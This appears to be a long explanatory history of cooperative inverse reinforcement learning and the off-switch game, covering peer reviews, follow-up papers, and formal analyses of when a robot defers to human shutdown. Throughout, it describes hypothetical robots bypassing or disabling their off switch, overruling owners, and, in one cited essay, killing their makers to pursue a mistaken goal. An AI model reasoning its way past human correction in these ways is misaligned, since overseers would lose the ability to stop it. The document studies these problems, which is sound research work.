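A simplified version of the example with two good spots, A and B, shows why. Suppose H divides ten steps between them and A is worth 1, but R does not know whether B is worth 0.8 or −1. With λ = 2, R expects about six steps at A if B is worth 0.8 and nearly all ten if B is worth −1, so H can show R which is true by how she divides her time. With λ = 0, R expects five steps at each spot in both cases and learns nothing. With a very high λ, R expects all ten steps at A in both cases, because A is the better spot either way, and H has no ordinary route that would let R distinguish the two cases.

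So a robot that allows for some human error is easier to teach than one that expects perfection. But the simulated H had a big advantage over a real user, because she knew her own weights exactly and could calculate what R would expect from her.

### Four reviews

NIPS sent the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, submission 1943, to four anonymous reviewers. It later published their reports with each reviewer's confidence rating but no quality scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. All four rated their confidence at 2, which meant that they had read everything and understood it reasonably well. Reviewer 1 referred to the paper's "coffee supplier" example, apparently mixing up the coffee in the introduction with the paperclips and staples.

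The reviewers liked the model better than the theorems. Reviewer 2 praised a "general unifying framework" that covers both IRL and optimal teaching, but had a mixed opinion overall and found the theoretical results quite straightforward. Reviewer 3 called the model novel and thought it might have practical impact, but did not find the theory particularly deep and wrote that the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important the model was. Reviewer 4 thought the paper was well written but doubted its technical quality and novelty.

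Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), a fellow student of Russell's who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that he and his coauthors built the game as the simplest base case, changing the Markov decision process as little as possible. If that was the aim, easy theorems are not a serious fault. But Reviewer 3's point then matters more, because the case for a simple model depends on how well it fits real situations, and the paper offered no evidence about that. Reviewer 1 made the same complaint and asked for experiments with real data to show that the model works in practice. The published version adds the λ experiment, which the preprint lacks, but has no data from people.

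Reviewer 1 also asked whether an expert demonstration falls short in the office-supplies game because H can make two items while R can make 90 or 100. In that example the difference is the reason, but the scale doesn't matter. If R could make only what H makes, then at θ = 0.49 an expert would make two staples and R would copy her, for a total of 2.04, while one of each from both players would be worth 2. Teaching wouldn't help either if R could make 90 staples, 45 of each or 90 paperclips. It helps in the paper's version because R's mixed batch has 100 items and its single-kind batches have 90, which gives the mixed batch an advantage over R's other options that none of H's options has.

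A person and a robot with identical abilities can still gain from teaching if they face different situations. In the grid task, the person and R control the same robot with the same moves, but R starts from a random square, so it may need to know about a good place that the person had no reason to visit.

Reviewer 2 wondered whether the grid results came from showing R only one route. The suspicion is reasonable, because a single best route poorly represents the behaviour that R's algorithm assumes. The teaching rule partly corrects for this, which may account for some of its gain. Several noisier demonstrations might have closed part of the gap without deliberate teaching, but the published paper does not include that comparison.

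### Nash equilibria and the disputed proofs

The preprint describes the best pair of policies as an optimal Nash equilibrium. Reviewer 2 objected that this concept comes from non-cooperative game theory and is a poor fit for a cooperative model. The term was legitimate, because "non-cooperative" in game theory means that the players can't make binding agreements, and they may still want the same thing. Reviewer 3 made the better objection that games can have several equilibria with different values, and that the paper had not justified using this solution concept.

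The published version drops the word "Nash" and uses the term "optimal policy pair". It adds the definition of best response that Reviewer 2 had noted was missing, and it retells the story of King Midas for readers who don't know it, as Reviewer 3 had wanted. It still leaves the problem of several equally good pairs to future work.

Five years later, when Filan asked how to think about equilibrium analysis of these games, Hadfield-Menell answered "Carefully" and said he thought it was most useful for finding limits. If R is still unsure about part of what H wants even under the best pair of policies, no other policy will fix this, and R and H need to interact more before anyone deploys the system.

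Reviewer 4 made the most serious criticism, calling the supplement's proof of Theorem 1 (the reduction to a single-agent POMDP) "either wrong or not clear enough". The coordinator's actions include a decision rule for H, and the reviewer thought this contradicted a statement that R can simulate the coordinator, presumably because R cannot carry out H's part.

The theorem still holds, because R never has to carry out H's part. R can work out H's decision rule from the public record without knowing θ, and it uses the rule only to interpret H's actions.

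Neither the published paper nor the preprint includes this argument in its main text, or the formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP that Reviewer 2 requested. Both refer readers to the supplement for the proofs. The argument does appear in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, so the complaint applies at most to how the proof was written in 2016. By 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treated the reduction as an established result, although three of its six authors had co-written the 2016 paper.

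Reviewer 4 also called the proof of Theorem 3 mathematically unsound, without giving a reason. The sums for the office-supplies game at θ = 0.49 are enough to prove the theorem, and the thesis gives both players' decision rules in full.

Reviewer 4 also doubted that the demonstration-by-expert assumption could apply fully in practice, but the paper had introduced that assumption to argue against relying on it.

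One objection to the set-up has held up better. Reviewer 2 found it strange that both players know the distribution from which θ is drawn, and suggested treating it as R's prior belief. That would be enough for R, but H also needs to know R's prior to predict how R will interpret her. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that most analysis of these games still lacked a rigorous way to choose the prior. He was more worried about features missing from it. For example, a recommender system that tracks how much people use a site, but has no feature for how much they regret using it, can't learn about regret from any amount of evidence.

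None of the four reviewers discussed long-term risk from AI. The closest any of them came was Reviewer 3's request for more about Midas. They judged the work as a model of learning from demonstration, or of cooperation between people and robots. Their approval is evidence that machine learning researchers found the model interesting, but not that they thought it would help to control very capable machines.

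"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" opens with Wiener's warning, the Midas legend and the dirt-dumping vacuum robot. It then mentions long-term implications for humanity, citing Bostrom, before the short-term benefits for self-driving cars and personal assistants. The paper states its long-term motive openly, but in only half a sentence. After the introduction, it discusses coffee, office supplies, grids and mathematics until it returns to Wiener at the end.

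This was partly deliberate, judging by what Hadfield-Menell told Filan. He described people today as the humans in a much messier game, trying to express their goals to future, more advanced systems. He said the limits on how well they can do so were part of the motivation for the paper, but "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

### A poster in Barcelona

The conference took place in Barcelona in December 2016. MIT's *Conference statistics* lists 568 papers accepted from 2,406 submissions, or 23.6%, against 403 of 1,838 the year before. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of reviewers at 3,000, nearly twice as many as in 2015, so a large share of them must have been new. In *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016* (2016), one reviewer recalled little appetite for discussion and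 admitted finding it hard to read the authors' replies carefully. Reviewing under such pressure selects papers only roughly, and the mix of misreadings and good questions in the reports on paper 1943 looks fairly typical of it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their work as a poster, at board 73. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview* lists 523 posters and 45 talks among the accepted papers. The paper's keywords were "Ranking and Preference Learning", "Game Theory and Econometrics" and "Active Learning"; AI safety was not among them.

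Some people had already read it as a safety paper. The online reading notes *Hadfield-Menell, et al., 2016* (August 2016) begin with the need to give AI interests that match our own, and add that the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow had recently questioned whether this is always a good idea. At a workshop on preference specification, safety researchers worked on how two players with no prior agreement might reach a good pair of policies, a problem the paper had left open. Their technical note, *general cooperative inverse rl convergence*, extends the game to worlds that the players can't fully observe. It gives conditions under which the players come close to an equilibrium, but describes these conditions as "arguably very strong".

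### Funding and the new centre at Berkeley

In the preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation, which supported Hadfield-Menell with a graduate fellowship. The published paper also acknowledges the Defense Sciences Office, which is part of DARPA, and Berkeley Deep Drive, a centre for research on self-driving cars. It adds two organisations concerned with long-term safety, the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter Russell had signed in 2015, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

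Russell and other academics founded the Center at Berkeley in 2016, and the university announced it at the end of August, between the preprint and the conference. Its faculty includes Abbeel, Dragan, and researchers at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that treats advanced AI as a major risk, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, and more than $12 million followed later. The Center made value alignment its main subject and IRL its main approach.

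The Center probably mattered more to the idea's future than the poster did. Three of the paper's four reviewers found it theoretically slight or doubted it outright, and it could easily have had no successors. The Center gave the authors money, students and colleagues with a reason to continue, and Hadfield-Menell's thesis lists it among the funders of his doctoral work, along with DARPA, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI.

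### Other safety research that year

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed practical problems that researchers could study in existing systems, such as agents that exploit flaws in their reward functions, agents that do damage while exploring, and the difficulty of supervising a system when human feedback is scarce. A student could run an experiment on one of these problems without accepting any general theory of what an AI system should be. CIRL required a larger commitment because it proposed a new definition of the machine's task.

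Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety. Only two were in the main programme: CIRL and a method by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause that lets an agent explore an unknown environment without getting into situations it can't reverse. The other four came from workshops. In one, Lipton and colleagues gave agents an "intrinsic fear" of states likely to lead to catastrophe, because agents that forget old mistakes tend to repeat them. In another, Finn and colleagues, including Abbeel, used a method similar to IRL to learn rewards from limited human feedback.

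Armstrong and Leike studied an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it, and so may have an incentive to manipulate the learning. R has no such incentive in a CIRL game, because its payoff depends on the true θ, which it cannot change. Misleading itself about θ would only make it act worse. The remaining workshop paper, by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, was a poster on a variant of CIRL with an off switch.

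Four of the six papers concerned IRL, and Berkeley researchers contributed to three of them. Krakovna thought IRL was promising but hoped for more varied safety research at the next conference.

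## The off-switch game and the objections to it, 2016 to 2025

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the CIRL game to the question behind Bostrom's worry, whether a machine would let people switch it off, and reduces it to one decision by one robot. The four researchers who wrote the CIRL paper also wrote this one, and they presented it in 2017 at IJCAI, an international AI conference. Russell later included the argument in the textbook.

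Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio lecture that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Some later commentators thought this would be easy, because a machine would not resist unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Russell answered that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

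In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a robot's objective so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, and they wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

### Act, switch off or wait

R is considering one action, which is worth U to H. H knows U, and R has only a belief about it, so U plays the part that θ plays in the general game. Both players receive the same payoff. R moves first and has three choices:

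- It can act at once, bypassing H and her off switch, and both receive U.
- It can switch itself off, and both receive 0.
- It can tell H what it intends to do and wait. H then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or presses the switch, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose that H is rational, meaning that she lets the action through when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting then pays U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U, the payoff for acting, and never less than 0, the payoff for switching off. The same holds on average over R's belief, so R's incentive to wait, the gap between waiting and its next best choice, can't be negative:

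$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0) \;\ge\; 0$$

The gap is strictly positive if R thinks U could be either positive or negative. R treats H's decision as free information about the sign of U, which never hurts an agent that will use it well.

For example, suppose a household robot is considering rearranging its owner's kitchen, and believes that the value of this to her is equally likely to be any number from −40 to 60. Acting at once is worth the mean, 10. In 60% of cases she would like the result, by 30 on average, which contributes 18 to the mean. In the other 40% she would dislike it, by 20 on average, which contributes −8. If the robot waits, she blocks the rearrangement whenever she would dislike it, which removes the −8. Waiting is therefore worth 18, compared with 10 for acting at once and 0 for switching off.

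A robot that is almost sure U is positive still prefers to wait, but only slightly. If it believes U is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 99, acting is worth 49 and waiting 49.005. If it is certain that U is 10, both are worth 10, and any chance that H presses the switch by mistake makes acting the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that a robot certain of H's preferences does best to wait only if H is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result with a human who judges the two options imperfectly. The expected value of her choice is a weighted average of the two options' values, which can't exceed the better one.

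R's preference for waiting also requires H's choice to depend on U. If she let actions through with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, the expected value of waiting would be p times the mean of U, and R would never strictly prefer to wait. R would learn no more about U from being switched off than from a power cut caused by lightning.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose that H makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the kitchen example, waiting now collects only a fraction 1 − e of the 18 and lets through a fraction e of the −8:

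$$18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e$$

Waiting is worth more than 10 as long as the error rate e is below 4/13, or about 31%. It is worth 15.4 at a 10% error rate but only 7.6 at 40%, so in the second case the robot goes ahead without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a less crude pattern of error, in which H makes more mistakes when little is at stake. Their H allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. Here β = 0 means perfect rationality and a large β means near-random choice, the reverse of β in the Boltzmann formula of the earlier literature. With β = 20 in the kitchen example, H is wrong about 24% of the time. Waiting is still worth about 13.7, compared with 11.7 if H made errors at that rate regardless of the stakes.

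For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they found a formula for the incentive:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ is the rate at which H's probability of approval rises with U. This rate is a rough measure of her rationality. C is the event that she overrules R's best guess. The first term is what R gains because her choices track U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. R is more willing to defer when it is uncertain and H is reliable, and less willing when it strongly favors or opposes the action.

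If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which R received a noisy reading of H's preference. R's incentive to wait rose with its uncertainty, but the value it produced peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence and fell beyond that point. The loss was greater when R had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Designers therefore have to give the robot the right amount of uncertainty, and most later critics doubt they can.

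### Obedience and its cost

The toddler example suggests that people do not want a robot that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a theorem. In its larger model, H gives R an order at every step. R learns about θ only from these orders and chooses whether to follow each one.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) proves that the best possible robot, R, obeys every order if and only if the human, H, is rational. If H sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that infers her preferences from all of them and acts on its mean estimate of those preferences does better than one that follows each order literally. The more mistakes she makes, the more R eventually gains by overruling her, although R takes longer to learn from noisier orders. In the long run, R follows an order only when it is the best one.

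The assumption that H is rational fails, and without it, R's deference can leave H worse off. This alone is not a defect in the off-switch game, because in those cases R serves her better by disobeying. It becomes a defect if R's model of her is wrong.

Suppose that a robot's owner cares about both speed and safety, but the robot's model of her preferences includes only speed. She can order it to drive slowly, at a medium pace or fast. Someone who cares only about speed should want one of the extremes, so the robot can't explain an order to drive at a medium pace and will override it from the first day. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Unnecessary features made robots more obedient and did no lasting harm.

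Their remedy has two parts. One is to estimate θ by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes H's orders most probable and ignoring prior beliefs. This gives the robot two properties that the theoretically optimal robot lacks. It follows H's first order whenever any robot of this kind would, and its behaviour doesn't depend on the designer's guess about how error-prone H is, because a wrong guess rescales all the weights together and leaves the best action unchanged.

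The other part is a trial period in which R obeys its first orders, ten in the simulations, and checks whether its model could have explained them. If the model often couldn't, R concludes that the model is missing features and obeys from then on. The simulated robot with this rule did better than the one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues recommended the long-term aim of building robots that decide for themselves when to obey, and robots that err on the side of obedience until then.

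### A sign error in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the off-switch game leaves out the situation an off switch is meant for, which is a fault in the machine, possibly in the part that decides whether to obey. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI, supported his research.

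In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. R can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 90% of cases R has the right formula. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error gives R the formula 2 + 52θ. This is greater than 1 for either value of θ, so R will choose the risky option whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1, H loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. She gets at most 2 in the other cases, so the game's expected value for her is negative whatever she does.

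An off switch that R may ignore doesn't help. A faulty R receives the instruction to shut down, updates its belief about θ, and carries on. If separate code forces R to obey a shutdown order, H can do well. She orders the safe option and shuts R down if it takes the risky path. This gives a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

Carey then let R bypass the state in which the switch works, and a faulty R did so. He tried two repairs. A large reward for shutting down made R shut itself down even when nothing was wrong, so it did no useful work. A compensating reward, equal to what R expected to receive if left running, worked if bypassing that state slightly reduced R's reward. It failed if bypassing the state slightly increased R's reward, for example because R could use the switch's parts for something else.

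The theorems of the off-switch game don't cover this case because they assume that R's belief about the reward is correct given the evidence. With the wrong formula or a wrong prior, more evidence may not bring R closer to the truth. Carey argued that Milli and colleagues' trial period doesn't fix this either. If R's software records a good action and a bad one under the same name, R will predict H's orders perfectly during the trial, then carry out the bad action every time. He wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, so he was rejecting uncertainty as a substitute for a working switch, not the whole framework.

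Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecified models as future work, so neither side disputed the mathematics, but they differed over how much to rely on its premise. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summed up the exchange as a debate over whether this behaviour in CIRL robots is a feature, as in Milli and colleagues' work, or a bug, as in Carey's. Both are right about the case they consider. A robot does the same calculation when it overrules a confused owner as when it overrules an owner who has noticed a sign error, and it can't tell which case it is in.

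### Any belief and any pattern of error

Carey kept H almost perfectly rational and gave R a faulty reward function. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) examined H instead, without introducing errors into R's beliefs. They objected that a normal belief about U and the smooth error curve are convenient assumptions that seldom hold. They also thought that a game-theoretic analysis should not include an irrational player.

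They solved this by replacing the H who errs with a rational player whose type is uncertain. With some probability she wants what H wants, and otherwise she wants the opposite. Since H has only two options, wanting the opposite produces the same behaviour as making a mistake. R's decision then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that H decides correctly in each of those two cases.

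This allows H to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. In the kitchen example, let her block good actions with probability $e_1$ and let bad ones through with probability $e_2$. Waiting is then worth $18(1-e_1) - 8e_2$, and it beats acting when

$$18e_1 + 8e_2 < 8$$

If H blocks every bad action, R should keep deferring to her until she also blocks about 44% of the good ones. If she never blocks a good action, deferring is never worse for R than acting without asking, however many bad actions she lets through, because R would have carried out all of those anyway. An overcautious supervisor can therefore give R a reason to stop asking, while one who approves too much cannot, even if she is useless as a safeguard.

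Wängberg and colleagues' result extends the off-switch game more than it refutes it. The earlier formulas do not hold in general, but R's deference still depends on its confidence in itself and in H. Wängberg and colleagues did question one part of the framing by treating the game as non-cooperative. R and H may disagree about what is good for H, and if R thinks she is too irrational to judge, it will not let her decide, even though it only wants to maximise her payoff.

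### A robot that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in their conclusion that their model is limited because H's decision about the switch is R's only source of information about U. If R had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI developed this into their main objection to the whole approach, which they called "fully updated deference". The article *updated deference* sets out the argument as it stood in 2017. A robot that defers because people know something it doesn't will do even better if it learns what they know, and then it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it will still be running when it has finished learning.

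Suppose R has a fourth choice in the kitchen example, which is to disable the switch, watch its owner until it knows U, and then rearrange the kitchen only if she would like it. If watching lowers the payoff by c, this choice is worth 18 − c, while waiting is worth 18 − 26e. If she errs 10% of the time, R prefers to disable the switch whenever c is less than 2.6.

So far the owner gets the kitchen she wants more often than if R had asked her. The harm comes when, for the reasons Carey gave, R converges on something other than what she wants. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses the example of a robot that has learned to care about its makers' favourite colour but also, through some error, wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It is unsure of the colour, so in theory it should let its makers stop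 it. Instead it asks them their favourite colour, kills them, and makes red paperclips. Alexander made the case deliberately outrageous, but he thought the same reasoning would apply to a robot whose final goal differed from the human one by 1%.

The obvious repairs conflict with one another. Making R believe that it can't learn about its goal by watching people would undermine its reason for deferring. R defers only because it believes that people tend to do what is good by the true standard, which makes their behaviour evidence about that standard. If R instead has doubts that no evidence could resolve, then according to *updated deference* it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, like a machine with a fixed objective. The article suggests that R would need to believe that its own reasoning about its goal will come out wrong even after it has taken account of people's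 attempts to stop it, but gives no way to build this.

In reply to Alexander's essay, Russell argued that a robot playing an assistance game would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. He added that the proposal is hard to understand without following how the robot reasons from a weak prior that converges gradually. He also objected to the complaint that inferring human values only moves the difficulty up a level. By that argument, he said, writing a correct algorithm for square roots is no progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky granted that learning preferences by a rule is real progress towards a machine that needs no off switch, but answered that it doesn't help with the switch itself, because a robot with a flawed rule will extract what it needs from people and then pursue the wrong goal.

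The disagreement is about R's prior. If R always gives some probability to what people really want, evidence can correct it, and nobody needs to switch it off once it has learned everything. But if the prior rules out what people really want, learning makes R more confident in a wrong answer. The off-switch game assumes a prior of the first kind, and MIRI held that nobody knew how to write one down for a very capable machine.

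The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. In the kitchen example, if each question reduces the payoff by more than 8, the robot does better not to ask, even when the owner is perfectly rational.

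### A human who sees less than the robot

Garber and colleagues, a group at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI that included Russell, changed a different assumption. In the original game, H knows her own preferences and everything that R knows. But the advanced machines that people would most want to be able to switch off are likely to know a great deal that people don't.

Their main example involves deleting files. H's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. R has obtained code to delete the files. It is written for version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only R knows which. The table gives the payoff for running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

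| H's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits, H learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best pair of policies is for R to run legacy code without asking and to wait only when the code is modern. H knows this, so when R asks, she can infer that the code is modern. She agrees if the version is 2.0, which gains 5, and refuses if it is 1.0, which avoids the crash. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. R acts without asking a perfectly rational H half the time, even though they want the same thing and R's reward function is correct.

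Garber and colleagues proved that R can always defer to H without loss if H knows everything that R knows, as in the original game, even if neither knows the full state of the world. If R knows everything that H knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving H more information can make R defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting H see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but R defers to her less often. Giving R less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting R send messages to H, if the messages are too limited for R to tell her everything. In one construction, a single extra message takes R from always deferring to almost never deferring.

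In theory, full communication solves the problem, because if R can tell the human everything it has observed, at least one optimal pair of policies has R always defer. Such communication is hard to arrange when R knows far more than a person can take in.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that avoids the switch to maximise the model's payoff can be a worry, because that payoff may not capture everything people care about. This is their answer to a defender of the game, who could also ask what is wrong with a robot skipping the question when that is best for H. They kept the other convenient assumptions (one round, no penalty for asking and a rational H) and left open how often such cases come up outside constructed examples.

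### Robots that do not value information

Every version so far assumes that R weighs its options by their average payoff. The philosopher Sven Neth challenged this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He argued that a robot might not defer because it might not value learning or, even if it does, might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

The claim that free information never hurts is a theorem about agents that maximise expected utility. Philosophers and economists have studied other rules for choosing under risk, and under some of them an agent can reasonably turn down free information. The choice of rule hardly matters if H is perfectly rational and knows U, because waiting is then at least as good as either alternative in every case, and almost any sensible rule will choose it. But if H ever makes mistakes, a robot that judges each option by its worst outcome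 will switch itself off, which is safe but useless, rather than ask an owner who might approve an action worth −40.

A robot that gives extra weight to good outcomes is more troubling. One standard way to model this is to replace the probability of doing better than any given amount with a larger number, such as its square root. In the kitchen example, such a robot stops deferring once its owner errs about 21% of the time, compared with 31% for a robot that has the same information and payoffs but maximizes expected utility. A designer who can choose the robot's decision rule can avoid this by choosing expected utility, but the original argument then depends on that choice as well as on R's uncertainty.

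Neth's other point is that R may misinterpret H. The e in 18 − 26e is R's estimate of how often its owner errs, which may differ from the true rate. A robot that wrongly puts it at 40% will value waiting at 7.6 and acting at 10, so it will rearrange the kitchen without asking. If the owner never errs, she will be 8 worse off on average than if the robot had waited. The robot will not discover its error from the switch, because it never gives her the chance to use it.

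## Algorithms for solving the game, and tests of the human's part, 2017 to 2019

Neth's robot plays a game with a single decision, and it never asks its owner because its model of H overestimates how often she errs. In a full CIRL game, R needs a model of everything H might do over many steps, and a way to compute a good policy from that model. Three of the four people who wrote the 2016 paper worked on the computation with colleagues at Berkeley in 2017 and 2018, and made good progress on small games. The evidence on whether real people behave as the computed solutions require was less encouraging.

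### Too many rules to choose from

In the coordinator reduction, the number of decision rules for H grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Suppose a person (H) and a robot (R) cook together with two ingredients, and the person has one of six recipes (θ) in mind. At each step, each of them adds one unit of either ingredient or does nothing. H has three actions and θ has six possible values, so there are $3^6 = 729$ decision rules for H. R, the only player that anyone can program, has just three actions, but the coordinator has to choose among 729 × 3 = 2,187 options at every step.

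The reduction also assumes that H never makes a mistake and that she and R have agreed on their policies beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) tried to drop both assumptions in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Without an agreement, H and R face an endless regress of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Fisac and colleagues stopped this regress with a model of teaching from cognitive science. In that model, a teacher picks examples that should lead the learner to the right idea, and the learner knows the teacher is doing so. The solution is a fixed point, where the way of teaching and the way of interpreting fit each other, so neither side has to reason further. Unlike this teacher, H in a CIRL game teaches only to the extent that teaching raises the shared payoff.

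H's choices are Boltzmann-rational, and R revises its belief by Bayes' rule on the assumption that she chooses in this way:

$$\pi_H(a^H) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H)\, b(\theta)$$

Here $b$ is R's belief before H acts and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. $Q$ is the best total the pair can expect from these actions, and it depends on $b'$ because R will act on its new belief. But $b'$ also depends on $Q$, because R interprets H's action according to how valuable it would have been to her under each θ. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each step it looks for a $Q$ and a belief update that are consistent. In an ordinary POMDP, the rule for updating beliefs is fixed in advance.

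The group tested this in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario H wants soup, but R starts out believing that she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn, H does nothing. Suppose that R gave salad a probability of 0.8 before this pause. If R assumes that H acts as though R already knew the recipe, the pause could fit either dish, since she might want salad and be leaving the spinach to R. R's belief then hardly changes, and it makes the wrong meal. If R assumes that H chooses her actions partly to inform it, it expects her to add the spinach herself if she wants salad. Say that she would pause 1 time in 10 if she wanted salad and 9 times in 10 if she wanted soup. The same pause then raises the probability of soup from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, and R switches to soup.

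Fisac and colleagues used "pedagogic" for an H who teaches and "pragmatic" for an R that interprets her actions as teaching. With four recipes, where a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time, they compared a pedagogic H and pragmatic R with an H who ignores R's beliefs and an R that runs plain IRL. The table gives the share of meals made correctly.

| How reliably H picks the better action | No teaching, plain IRL | Pedagogic H, pragmatic R |
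|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

A fairly error-prone H who teaches does about as well as a perfect H who doesn't. However, the simulated H followed the same formula that R used to interpret her, so the table shows how much teaching helps if people behave like the model. The simulation did not test whether they do.

The method also doesn't determine which of several equally good conventions to use, such as whether pressing a blue button asks for a blue object or a red one. People tend to settle on the obvious one, and the group thought robots would need to do the same. The game remains hard to solve with this method, since the resulting problem is like a POMDP, and POMDPs are PSPACE-complete.

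### Letting H choose for herself

Dhruv Malik, Malayandi Palaniappan and four colleagues removed the exponent from the number of options in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. They noticed that the coordinator doesn't need to search through every decision rule for H, because H knows θ and can find her own best action once she knows how R will respond. An algorithm that plans backwards from the end has already computed R's response at each step.

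Malik and colleagues use the example of a meal made from meat, bread and tomatoes. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and a soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. On each turn, each player makes one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both players receive a reward of 1 if they finish the meal H wants and 0 otherwise. In two turns they can make at most four units, so neither has time to correct a mistake.

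1. It takes a *conditional plan* for R, which consists of an action now and a further plan for each thing H might do. One such plan is: make meat now; next turn, make bread if H made tomatoes or did nothing, and make tomatoes if she made bread.
2. For every combination of world state and θ, it looks up what each of the follow-up plans is worth. It has these numbers already, because it started from the last step.
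3. It computes what each of H's actions is worth to her under R's plan. This is her Q-value, $Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$, where σ is R's plan, $s$ includes θ, $v(a^H)$ is the follow-up plan that R will adopt after $a^H$, and α is the value of that follow-up plan in each state.
4. It assumes that H takes the best action and ignores all the others, so the value of the whole plan in state $s$ is

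$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

5. It discards every plan that is not the best for any belief R could hold, and moves one step back.

The formula in step 4 is a Bellman update, the calculation that standard planning algorithms repeat at every step, with H's maximisation built in. For the plan in step 1, H's first move has these values:

| H's first move | If she wants a sandwich | If she wants soup |
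|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The best entry in each column is 1, so this plan always succeeds, whatever R believed at the start. The method establishes this by comparing four numbers in each column, whereas the coordinator would have had to consider 16 decision rules for H for each of R's actions.

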